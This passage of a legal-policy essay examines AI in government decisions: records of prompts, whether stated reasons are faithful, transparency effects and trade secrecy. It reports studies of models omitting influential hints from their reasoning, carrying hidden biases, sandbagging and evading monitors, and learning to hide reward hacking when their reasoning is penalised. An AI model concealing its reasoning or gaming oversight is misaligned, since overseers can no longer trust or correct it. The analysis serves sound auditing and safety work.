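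The memorandum also supports an agency that wants to keep the prompts. An agency's policies must protect the rights of people affected by government action and make proper scrutiny possible, and the agency should preserve whatever it needs for legal reasons. For example, when an employee uses AI to search for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency may require the prompts to be kept in the case file so that it can later prove how it searched. The same reasoning would apply at least as strongly to prompts that help decide who gets a benefit, though each agency decides for itself whether to keep them.

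The memorandum does not address the separate duty to save evidence for a lawsuit, which arises once litigation is reasonably foreseeable. Litigation was easy to foresee when the government canceled 1,400 grants in three days, but it is harder to foresee when an official refuses a single flood claim.

Commercial software such as ChatGPT is generally not a federal record unless the agency has significantly modified it, so an agency might keep every prompt and answer but no copy of the model that produced them. If the vendor has retired that version by the time the farmer sues, an expert will have the log to read but no way to rerun the decision.

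#### Do prompts belong in the administrative record?

A court might not see a prompt that an agency has saved. The Federal Records Act governs what an agency keeps, while the administrative record is the smaller set of materials behind one decision. McMahon treated evidence of AI use as part of that set, since she listed it among the things missing from the original 27 documents.

Her definition supports this for outputs. An official who reads a model's answer and acts on it has considered it, just as if it were a consultant's report. The prompt should normally be included with the answer, because the answer means little without the question. A "yes" in Fox's spreadsheet might suggest a project devoted to diversity training, but he had asked whether the project related to diversity at all.

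The best argument on the other side is that a prompt can reveal an official's thinking. Someone who types "what are the weak points in this farmer's claim?" is doing roughly what they would do when talking to an aide. An agency could argue that a private exchange with a chatbot is as deliberative as a staff memo, which *Oceana* would normally keep out of the record. If courts put every such exchange in the record, challengers would see officials' reasoning in a way the mental-process bar has long prevented.

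A sensible line would depend on what the prompt was for. Fox asked ChatGPT the same question about more than a thousand projects and used the answers to sort them. A prompt used that way works like a rule or a scoring form, and courts would expect to see the form if a human clerk had filled it in. A request for drafting help or possible objections is closer to internal advice. Some prompts will do both, and an official could disguise one kind as the other, so judges would sometimes have to read prompts privately to tell which kind they were.

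A rule about what belongs in the record would have failed in this case if it had relied on what the NEH's leaders knew. McDonald could not have disclosed the use of a tool he had never heard about. Caputo's proposed dossier on each AI system would have had the same problem, because nobody had told the agency's head there was a system to document. A duty to disclose would have to apply to the person who types the prompt. Before certifying that its record was complete, the agency would have to ask everyone who worked on the decision whether they had used AI.

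## Whether stated reasons match the real grounds of a decision

When a court holds the farm agency to its 35 percent threshold, it doesn't matter whether the threshold influenced the official, because the letter commits the agency to it. But a challenger who alleges pretext treats the letter as evidence of what produced the decision, and an auditor who reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble treats that reasoning the same way. Psychologists have tested how reliable such evidence is when it comes from people, and AI researchers have run similar tests on language models.

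### What people can report about their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

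In another experiment, 81 male students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon," then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, such as "Tide," from 10 to 20 percent on average. Most students could remember the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

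Some of those explanations were probably true. If 20 in 100 students say "Tide" after learning the pair and 10 in 100 would have said it anyway, about half of the 20 did not need the pair. The experiment shows that the pairs influenced the group, but not which students. The paired tests on flood claims have the same limit.

People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. In one experiment, students read an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns, some with a description of the baby's messy crib and some without. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract, but 86 percent of those who read the description thought it had added to the impact.

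Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people do not observe the causes of their judgments. They rely on everyday theories about what usually causes such a judgment, and they are right when the real cause is obvious. Students who had not read the crib description predicted almost the same effect as those who had. On this account, an official who refuses a flood claim because the photographs show healthy corn will probably report that reason correctly, but one who refuses it partly because it is the fortieth claim of the afternoon will probably give the same reason.

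Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments do not give an error rate for ordinary decisions. They also said they were no better than their participants at predicting what would matter. Officials, moreover, have a file and a rule to draw on, whereas someone choosing between identical stockings has no good reason to give. Psychologists who defend verbal reports argue that what people say while working on a problem can be good evidence even if their later explanations are not. This is a reason to prefer notes from the time of a decision to an interview years afterward.

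### Swapped photographs

*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the design of a 2005 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, which tested whether people notice when they are defending a choice they never made. Participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces, and the experimenter handed them the photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected face instead. Participants missed 87 percent of the swaps at the time, and 70 percent remained undetected after the experiment. Some explained their choice by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had.

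*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations of real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity. A judge who listens for vagueness or hesitation may therefore learn little about whether an explanation is true.

The result has held up fairly well. In a computerized version in Singapore, reported in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants noticed 16.9 percent of the swaps, compared with 13 percent in the original. They were more likely to notice a swap when they had felt sure of their choice, and after they had already caught one. Explaining a choice they had not made also shifted their preferences toward it, although the shift lasted minutes rather than days.

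The main challenge to these experiments is that participants who say nothing may still have noticed the swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports signs in participants' pupils and behavior that they detected some swaps without saying so. If so, some of them may have been going along with the experimenter, and the results exaggerate how little people know about their choices. But for a court, a witness who senses that something is wrong and still gives a smooth explanation is no more reliable than one who is sincerely mistaken.

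### Letters and later testimony

This research gives reason to doubt both the refusal letter and anything the official says about it later. The official may sincerely believe a stated reason that had little effect on the decision. If a lawyer asks about it two years later, the official will probably rely on the same everyday theories, with a weaker memory and a lawsuit to worry about. This is a better argument for the mental-process bar than Justice Frankfurter's comparison of officials with judges, and it fits Secretary Volpe's mistaken memory of the Memphis decision.

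Questioning officials can still be useful. The experiments mostly tested whether people know what influenced them, not whether they remember what happened. The students in the word-pair experiment could recall the pairs. An official may likewise remember that a supervisor called about the claim, or that nobody opened the photographs, without knowing how much either fact mattered. Much of the useful testimony in the earlier cases was about events, such as who wrote Secretary Wallace's findings or whether the head of the NEH knew about ChatGPT.

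Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by counting people's choices. Asking people for their reasons would not have revealed it. A court that wants to know why an official made a decision should likewise compare how the official treated similar claims, as *Arlington Heights* allows. A judge who asks only whether the stated reason sounds plausible is likely to make the same mistakes as the official, since both rely on the same everyday theories about why people act.

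### Planting a hint in the question

Researchers can plant a cue to influence a language model's answer and check whether its written reasoning mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues such as a supposed expert's answer changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

Chen and colleagues ran a larger test in 2025, adding hints to multiple-choice exam questions. Each hint pointed to one of the options. Some hints were a user's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a visual mark beside the option. Others put the answer in the question's metadata, in leaked grading code, or in a message offering information from unauthorized access. If the model chose the suggested option only when the hint was present, the researchers treated the hint as having influenced the answer. They then checked whether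 the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more, they still mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. The equivalent in the flood case would be a model that refuses a claim because of a supervisor's note in the file, then writes three paragraphs about the photographs without mentioning the note.

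These percentages are less exact than they look. A model may change its answer on a second attempt without relying on the hint, in which case an explanation that omits the hint is accurate. It is also difficult to decide what counts as an acknowledgment. In earlier work, Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 answers and got overall rates that varied by 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was a user's opinion, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance.

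A model can also give a wrong account of how it reached an answer when there is no hint to hide. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using methods related to those in the section on internal computation. One part of the computation estimated the rough size of the sum. Another used a memorized fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

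According to the researchers, the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's explanations, and learned to add by a separate process. Nisbett and Wilson similarly proposed that people give the explanation that usually fits. The example is only one short sum, but it shows that an account can be false without any attempt to deceive.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

On exam questions with planted hints, the gap between stated and real reasons is much smaller for some models that reason at length before answering than for models that don't. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason at length. The 59 percent figure is 20 percentage points higher than the one Chen and colleagues reported for the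 same model, so comparisons between studies need care.

Young repeated the six-hint test in March 2026 on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hints that influenced it 39.7 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

The rates were lowest when the hint was an earlier answer (35.5 percent) or a user's opinion (53.9 percent). That is unfortunate for government agencies, because a flood file may well contain a previous refusal or a supervisor's view.

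An auditor's findings also depend on whether the auditor reads the model's reasoning or only its answer. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the written reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A keyword search can't establish that, since a model may mention a hint to reject it, and there is little reason to discuss hints when answering an exam question. But an agency that saves only the final answers would lose most of the acknowledgments.

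#### Hiring, loans and admissions

Tests with planted hints may not reflect ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without such hints, for example by asking a model two logically contradictory questions and checking whether it gave the same answer to both with different arguments. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

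Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied decisions closer to those an agency makes. They gave seven models job applications, loan applications and university applications. A separate language model read a few applications and proposed factors that might affect the decision. The researchers then tested each factor using paired applications and McNemar's test, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of factors tested. They reported a factor as hidden if the models cited it in their written reasoning in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

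In one loan test, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model treated the applicant's debts as too high for their income in one version and as outweighed by their creditworthiness in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed. Several models also favored women or applicants with names common among Black people when screening job applications, usually by three to five points.

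These effects are small, and about a third of the effects the study reports have confidence intervals that include zero. Many other factors did appear in the models' stated reasons. But the pipeline partly answers the objection that black-box auditors test only for what they think of. It found hidden preferences that earlier researchers had not looked for, such as one for applicants who speak Spanish.

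#### Explanations as predictions

An explanation can also be useful without being complete. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decisions in similar cases. The observer, another AI model, saw a decision about one patient, for instance, and predicted the decision about a second patient who differed in one or two details. It did this with and without the explanation. The researchers scored the improvement as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

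(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 36.5 percent, so the best explanations corrected only about a third of the observers' mistakes.

A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by another model that had made the same decision, even when the other model was stronger. But in the experiments on people, outsiders' guesses about an influence were often as good as the reports of those who had experienced it. The two kinds of experiment measure different things, but the result for models suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

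Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

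Mayne and colleagues found little sign that misleading explanations typically cover for bias, as the one in that example seems to. When models predicted people's incomes, changing someone's education made a highly misleading explanation about 40 percent more likely, while changing their race or sex made almost no difference. Most failures seemed to occur because complicated judgments are hard to explain. This is compatible with what Arcuschin and colleagues found, since a preference that changes only a few decisions in a hundred would barely affect the observers' accuracy.

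More capable models do not always explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models succeeded much more often at editing a text so that their own answer about it would change. Mayne and colleagues found steady improvement with size in one family of open models but no clear trend among the leading commercial ones.

#### Evidence of misconduct

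One leading model's written reasoning has become less useful for catching misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what that reasoning contains. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

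OpenAI points out that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the model's system card, its published safety report, showing that the company also measured evasion without encouraging it. The lower rate of violations also doesn't show that Astra is easier to monitor, because a model that misbehaves less often can still leave less evidence when it does.

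### Mistakes, omissions and pretexts

A stated reason may differ from the real one because of an honest mistake, an omission or a deliberate pretext. The law treats these very differently, and an auditor should too.

| Failure | Example from the flood claim | Bad faith in law? | Could an audit of outputs and logs catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The official believes the photographs decided it, but fatigue did | No | Sometimes, by testing similar claims |
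| Omission | The crop loss mattered, but so did the county's budget, which the letter leaves out | Usually not | Often, by changing the missing factor |
| Deliberate pretext | The official refuses to save money and invents a crop-loss figure | Yes | If someone wrote down the real reason; otherwise it may look like an omission |

An honest mistake, like Volpe's, is not bad faith. Reading an AI system's log will rarely expose a mistaken explanation, because the explanation can still be coherent. Testing the system on similar cases may expose it, since a wrong explanation should sometimes predict the wrong decision. But the explanation in the addition example would probably pass that test, because the school method and the model's own method give the same answer whenever both work. The researchers found the difference by inspecting the model's computation.

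Leaving out a reason is often lawful, since the census ruling lets officials have unstated reasons alongside a genuine stated one. It becomes a legal problem when the law forbids the omitted factor, such as race. Even then, the requirement of a discriminatory purpose is hard to apply to an official who sincerely doesn't know that race influenced the decision. AI systems are easier to check for this kind of failure than people, because an auditor can measure how race influences a model's decisions without settling whether the model had a purpose.

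Only deliberate pretext clearly fits the purpose of the bad-faith exception. Courts have usually caught it through something an official wrote or said, like the Commerce Department director's remark about finding the best rationale. A model's log can contain the same kind of evidence if the ground in the model's written reasoning differs from the one in its answer. But the answer may leave something out because nobody asked for it, so the auditor has to ask the model directly and see whether it gives a false reason.

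If the written reasoning contains no trace of the real ground, an investigator may not be able to tell a pretext from an honest mistake by behavior alone. The replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack, for example, could not show whether the model had made up an excuse or had reasoned badly. To call it a pretext, an investigator would need evidence that the model represented the real ground internally and gave a different one anyway. Interpretability might eventually provide that evidence, but current tools cannot do so reliably.

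## Whether exposing deliberation changes what is written down

Officials who expect a court to read their memos may write them differently. Courts cite this risk to justify both the mental-process bar and the deliberative process privilege, and the judges in the Diablo Canyon case argued about it without data. Data are scarce because a researcher needs an accurate record of what people said when they thought no outsider would see their words. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, accidentally produced such a record.

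### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. From the mid-1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, then recorded over the tapes. Members assumed that only the minutes survived, but the staff had also kept a typed, nearly word-for-word transcript of each meeting.

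Most members learned this in October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned a House committee that publishing members' half-formed ideas would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements." *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) recounts that the Fed nevertheless soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. Members expected it to do the same with new ones, and it formally adopted that policy in February 1995. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew the public would read it.

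Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the change to test whether publicity discourages disagreement. The committee's votes were usually unanimous or close to it, but members disagreed more in discussion. Meade and Stasavage therefore used 1,205 stated preferences that Meade had recorded from the transcripts for 1989 to 1997. Each showed whether a member accepted Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a higher or lower one. After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement with him.

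A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, because the economy also changed and members may have had less to disagree about. Hansen and colleagues tried to solve this problem by comparing newcomers with veterans. If members worry about their reputations, publicity should affect newcomers more, since outsiders know less about their ability. The researchers studied the 19 people serving in October 1993, over four years on either side of the change, and estimated this equation for each measure of how members spoke:

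measure = member's usual level + meeting's overall level + *η* × experience + *φ* × experience × (1 after the change, 0 before)

The first two terms allow for talkative members and unusual meetings. *φ* measures how much the effect of experience differed after the change. For numerals spoken in the economic discussion, it was −0.21. A member with 20 fewer years at the Fed than a veteran therefore used about 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 more numerals per meeting, relative to the veteran, than before, an increase of about half the earlier average.

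Each meeting had two main discussions. Members spent weeks preparing for the one on the economy. In the policy discussion, Greenspan spoke first and the others had to respond.

| Measure | Economy: average member | Economy: newcomer relative to veteran | Policy: average member | Policy: newcomer relative to veteran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | No clear change | +30% | No clear change |
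| Separate statements | No clear change | No clear change | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | No clear change | −29% | −52% |
| Numerals | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |

In the policy discussion, members gave longer speeches and asked fewer questions, much as Greenspan had feared. The Fed began lightly editing its transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interjections, which could account for some of the average decline in questions. Editing is less likely to explain why newcomers' questions fell so much more than veterans' did.

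The rise in numerals suggests that newcomers also came better prepared. Software sorted the committee's vocabulary into 40 topics by which words tended to occur together. In the economic discussion, newcomers spent more time on data and raised topics their colleagues were not covering. In the policy discussion, they kept to a narrower range of topics.

To weigh these effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how well the topics one member raised predicted what others discussed later. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, including with Greenspan, and the researchers concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. The measure is imperfect because a newcomer who sticks to the committee's favorite topics will also seem to predict what it discusses next. That problem is smaller within a single meeting, where newcomers brought less common topics to the economic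 discussion and still gained influence over the policy discussion.

The evidence on dissent is fragile. Newcomers became 3.5 percent more likely than veterans to go along with Greenspan, according to a prediction based on their topics, but this result lost statistical significance when the researchers used 70 topics. They also found no significant difference when they applied the same method to Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent. The evidence on preparation has a weakness too. When the researchers tested a false date for the change, October 1990, newcomers' use of numerals rose similarly, though that rise could have been chance.

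The courts are therefore right that exposure changes what people say, but the Fed's experience does not show that exposure makes advice worse overall. Neither study measured whether interest-rate decisions got better or worse. The Fed's members also knew that everything they said would become public in five years, whereas an official writing a memo about a flood claim faces only a small chance that a judge will read it. But if reputation drives the effect, junior staff might be more cautious than the Fed's newcomers, who were already governors and bank presidents.

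### Moving the discussion elsewhere

People can also respond to exposure by talking where nobody keeps a record. Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, recalled that when he joined, Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues doubt that such conversations explain their results, because the results became stronger when they left the governors out of the analysis.

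Open-meeting rules give federal agencies a reason to make decisions outside meetings. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 covers the about 70 agencies run by a board or commission. If enough members to take official action meet to discuss the agency's business, the agency must usually give a week's notice and let the public attend. The Act does not cover conversations among fewer members or notational voting, in which members vote by exchanging documents.

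In 2014 the Administrative Conference of the United States reported a survey in which 14 of 32 agencies said they settled more than 75 percent of matters by notational voting, in which members vote in writing without meeting. Critics say this defeats the purpose of the Government in the Sunshine Act. Agencies reply that they could not get through their work if every decision needed a full meeting. The survey does not show which explanation matters more, because it did not compare these agencies with how they worked before the Act.

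Officials also complained that the Act made brainstorming risky and strained relations among members. The problem is worst on a three-member commission, where any substantive conversation between two members can count as a meeting. But the officials generally said they could still do their jobs, which is fairly persuasive because they had good reason to exaggerate the damage.

In 1995, a committee of the Conference proposed a test. For five to seven years, some agencies would meet privately and publish a detailed summary within five days. In return, they would stop using notational voting for important matters and hold regular public meetings. The Conference temporarily closed before its full membership could consider the plan, but it was still interested in the idea in 2014.

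A rule meant to expose deliberation may leave courts with a less complete record. If staff at the farm agency learn that judges will read their memos about flood claims, they may discuss the difficult claims by phone instead.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also lead a language model to leave things out of its log, even though the model has no career to protect. Sometimes the model can score well by taking a shortcut, such as copying the inspector's crop-loss figure without checking it against the photographs. If training also penalizes shortcuts mentioned in the model's written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by checking the photographs or by not mentioning that it didn't.

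Google found evidence of this when it analyzed a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words connected with shortcuts appeared 61 percent less often by the end of training, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

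Meanwhile, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to about 46. An auditor who searched the log for words about shortcuts would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

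In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. However, this was one small run and not part of training any model Google released. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its log remained useful.

OpenAI had reported a similar result earlier. Its researchers found, as thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, that monitoring a model's written reasoning could catch misconduct far more accurately than monitoring its actions alone. But when they trained the model to satisfy the monitor, it could quickly learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. This is awkward for developers, who will be more tempted to use a log in training the more it reveals.

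Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8 percent of models' written reasoning to the system that assigned rewards. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. This exposure gives an auditor a reason to trust the reasoning less, though it does not show how much the reasoning changed.

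Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough to keep it honest. Developers often add a general penalty, called a KL penalty, to stop a model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a model trained with this penalty learned to take shortcuts while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. One likely explanation is that the earlier version would have written honest-sounding reasoning, so the penalty favored similar text.

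### Reading a log and training on it

An official who learns that a judge has read last year's memos may write more carefully this year. But reading a model's log doesn't change its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so the model will handle the next flood claim exactly as it would have anyway, however many logs an auditor reads. The model changes only if someone trains it again, for example by penalizing the sentences that the auditor found troubling.

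People and models are somewhat alike in this respect. An official whose boss reprimands them for a frank memo will probably write fewer of them, which is a little like training. Models can also anticipate an audience. In an example from OpenAI, a model told not to use code considered using it anyway because nobody might know, then reasoned that a monitor could see it and decided to obey. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, found that changing what DeepSeek v4 Pro believed about oversight affected whether it exploited loopholes in its tasks.

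Auditors can measure this kind of anticipation directly by running the same flood claims with and without a notice that someone will review the log, then comparing both the decisions and the reasoning. They can repeat this test thousands of times with everything else held constant, whereas the Fed could run its experiment only once, with 19 people and a changing economy.

Before relying on written reasoning, an auditor should ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalized it, even by accident. The auditor should also compare the reasoning with independent evidence of what the model did, such as whether it opened the photographs. Fewer mentions of misconduct in the reasoning are good news only if the misconduct itself has declined. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose tests to track how much a model's reasoning reveals, because reasoning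 may become less informative with different training methods or larger models.

When an audit finds a problem, the developer should avoid fixing it by penalizing the reasoning that exposed it. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes the alternative of using reinforcement learning to reward only what the model does, regardless of its reasoning. An earlier stage of that training did put some pressure on the reasoning, so the two were not fully separated. Scoring only the outcome also makes it harder to catch a model that gets the right answer for a bad reason.

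An agency's log also contains what its officials typed. Officials who know that a court may read their prompts may ask blander questions or use a personal account, so the concern about candor still applies to that part of the log.

### Training on readings of the internals

The same problem can arise if developers train a model on readings of its internal computation. Suppose a developer uses a probe that detects a farmer's race from the score *w·h + b*, and penalizes the model whenever the score is positive, hoping the model will stop using race.

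In a model with two internal numbers, *h* might be (1, 0) for Black farmers and (−1, 0) for white farmers. A probe with *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0 would separate the two groups perfectly. After training, *h* might become (0, 1) for Black farmers and (0, −1) for white farmers. The probe now gives every farmer a score of zero, but the second number still records race, and the model can still use it to refuse claims. A real model has thousands of such numbers, so the information could be in many more places.

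This example shows what could happen, but not how often. Internal readings also have an advantage over written reasoning, because a model that acts on race can leave it out of its written reasoning, but some trace of it must remain in the computation. An auditor may be able to find that trace by building a new probe after training, or by changing the name on the application and checking whether the decision changes. Developers who train on internal readings should therefore let auditors keep some probes and tests that are not used in training.

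## Whether AI systems should have the shield that officials have

The bar on examining a decision-maker's mental processes rests on the assumption that the decision-maker is a person with a job to do. An official who signs the refusal of a flood claim on a language model's recommendation still fits that description. The company that built the model fits it less well, and the model hardly fits it at all.

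### Which rationales carry over

An official who expects to defend every decision in court may start making whichever decisions are easiest to defend, but inspecting a model doesn't have this effect because it leaves the weights unchanged. There is also little reason to make a model independent of its overseers, as a judge is, since the agency chose it, wrote its instructions and can replace it at any time. The developer has a better claim to independence, because a government that could inspect a model whenever it liked might press the developer to change answers on political subjects. That is a reason to limit who inspects and for what purpose, but not to rule out inspection. Officials would keep their own shield, because the *Morgan* cases forbid the kind of question a lawyer would need to ask to find out why they accepted a model's advice.

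Engineers who find a safety problem need to discuss it bluntly, so candor is a concern for them as it is for officials. A model has no reputation to protect, but training can teach it to leave things out.

Testifying took Secretary Wallace away from his department, but an auditor can question a copy of a model for a month while the original keeps processing claims. The company's engineers may lose weeks setting up the access. The official may have to testify less, because the auditor can answer some questions from time stamps and saved prompts.

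Respect between branches does not protect a private company, which courts can order to produce documents like any other business. The agency using the model is part of the executive branch, and a judge who inspected the model and ruled that it should have given the photographs more weight would be taking over a judgment that Congress gave to the agency. But this is an objection to how the judge uses the findings. The judge could instead send the claim back for a new decision, which would leave the judgment with the agency.

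A model's account of itself is unreliable, as an official's testimony is. That unreliability was a strong argument for the bar on questioning officials about their reasoning, because a court had few other ways to learn what they were thinking. But a model can be tested through reruns and interventions, which both sides can check, so the unreliability of its account is a reason to rely on those tests instead.

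### Trade secrets, security, privacy and cost

Developers have other grounds for refusing access. A competitor could copy their methods, and a thief who obtained a model's weights could run it without its safeguards. Logs and training data contain other people's personal information, and an auditor checking whether a farmer was treated like the neighbors has to read the neighbors' files. Deep audits also cost money.

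These interests are real, but unlike those behind the mental-process bar, they concern who sees the material. A court can therefore often protect them by restricting access to a judge, a regulator or an expert bound to secrecy.

American courts have considered trade secrecy mainly in disputes over scoring programs far simpler than language models. A leading case is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending on three scales from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness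 of the crime and Loomis's history. The sentences included six years of confinement.

COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, would not disclose how the program weighed each factor. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check whether his sentence rested on accurate information. The court answered that he could check the program's inputs, because his report listed 21 questions and answers, such as how often police had arrested him. It let judges keep using COMPAS, but not as the deciding factor in whether someone could be safely supervised in the community. It also required each report to include a warning to the judge that the formula was secret, that nobody had completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population, that some studies raised questions about racial bias, and that such tools need constant rechecking.

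Checking the inputs is useful because many mistakes come from wrong data. But a farmer who confirms that a model received the right yield figure doesn't know whether the figure made any difference. The limit on how much a score may count is also hard to enforce. The sentencing judge stated at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and nobody could test that claim. Under *Chenery*, an agency could not defend a decision with that kind of explanation.

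Secrecy did not prevent every audit. Without knowing the formula, the news organization ProPublica could compare the COMPAS scores with what the defendants did afterward. The court cited ProPublica's analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

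#### The Houston teachers

A federal judge in Texas gave secrecy less protection the next year. Houston's school district rated teachers with a program called EVAAS, which compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. In 2012 the district made low EVAAS scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and it set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The program's developer, SAS, would not reveal its code even to the district, and the district did not verify the EVAAS scores. The teachers' expert, who had far more access than any teacher would get, could not reproduce them.

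In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers pursue their claim that they had no fair way to contest their scores. He relied on an earlier appeals court decision about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, and the court held that the controllers should have had a chance to run their own tests.

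Smith used "accuracy" narrowly, to mean that SAS had applied its own formula correctly to the right data. He ruled for the district on the separate question of whether the formula measured good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools." The teachers needed only a way to repeat the calculation, not an explanation of it.

Even that was difficult, because each score depended on everyone else's. A teacher would have needed the data behind all of them, including the test results of other teachers' students. The district had also told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report.

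Smith did not make SAS disclose anything. He wrote that if an agency's use of a secret algorithm denies people due process, a court should overturn the agency's policy while "leaving the trade secrets intact." This is the most convincing answer to trade secrecy in the American cases. The vendor keeps its secret, and the agency has to find another tool or negotiate for access before buying one. Although a court could not require an agency to hire only officials whose minds it can inspect, it can stop an agency from relying on a program that nobody can check.

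The ruling has limited authority because it came from a single trial-level judge and did not finally decide the teachers' claim. The facts were also unusually favorable to the teachers, because Houston had made its scores close to decisive, whereas Loomis's score was supposed to be one factor among several.

#### A secret that only the court sees

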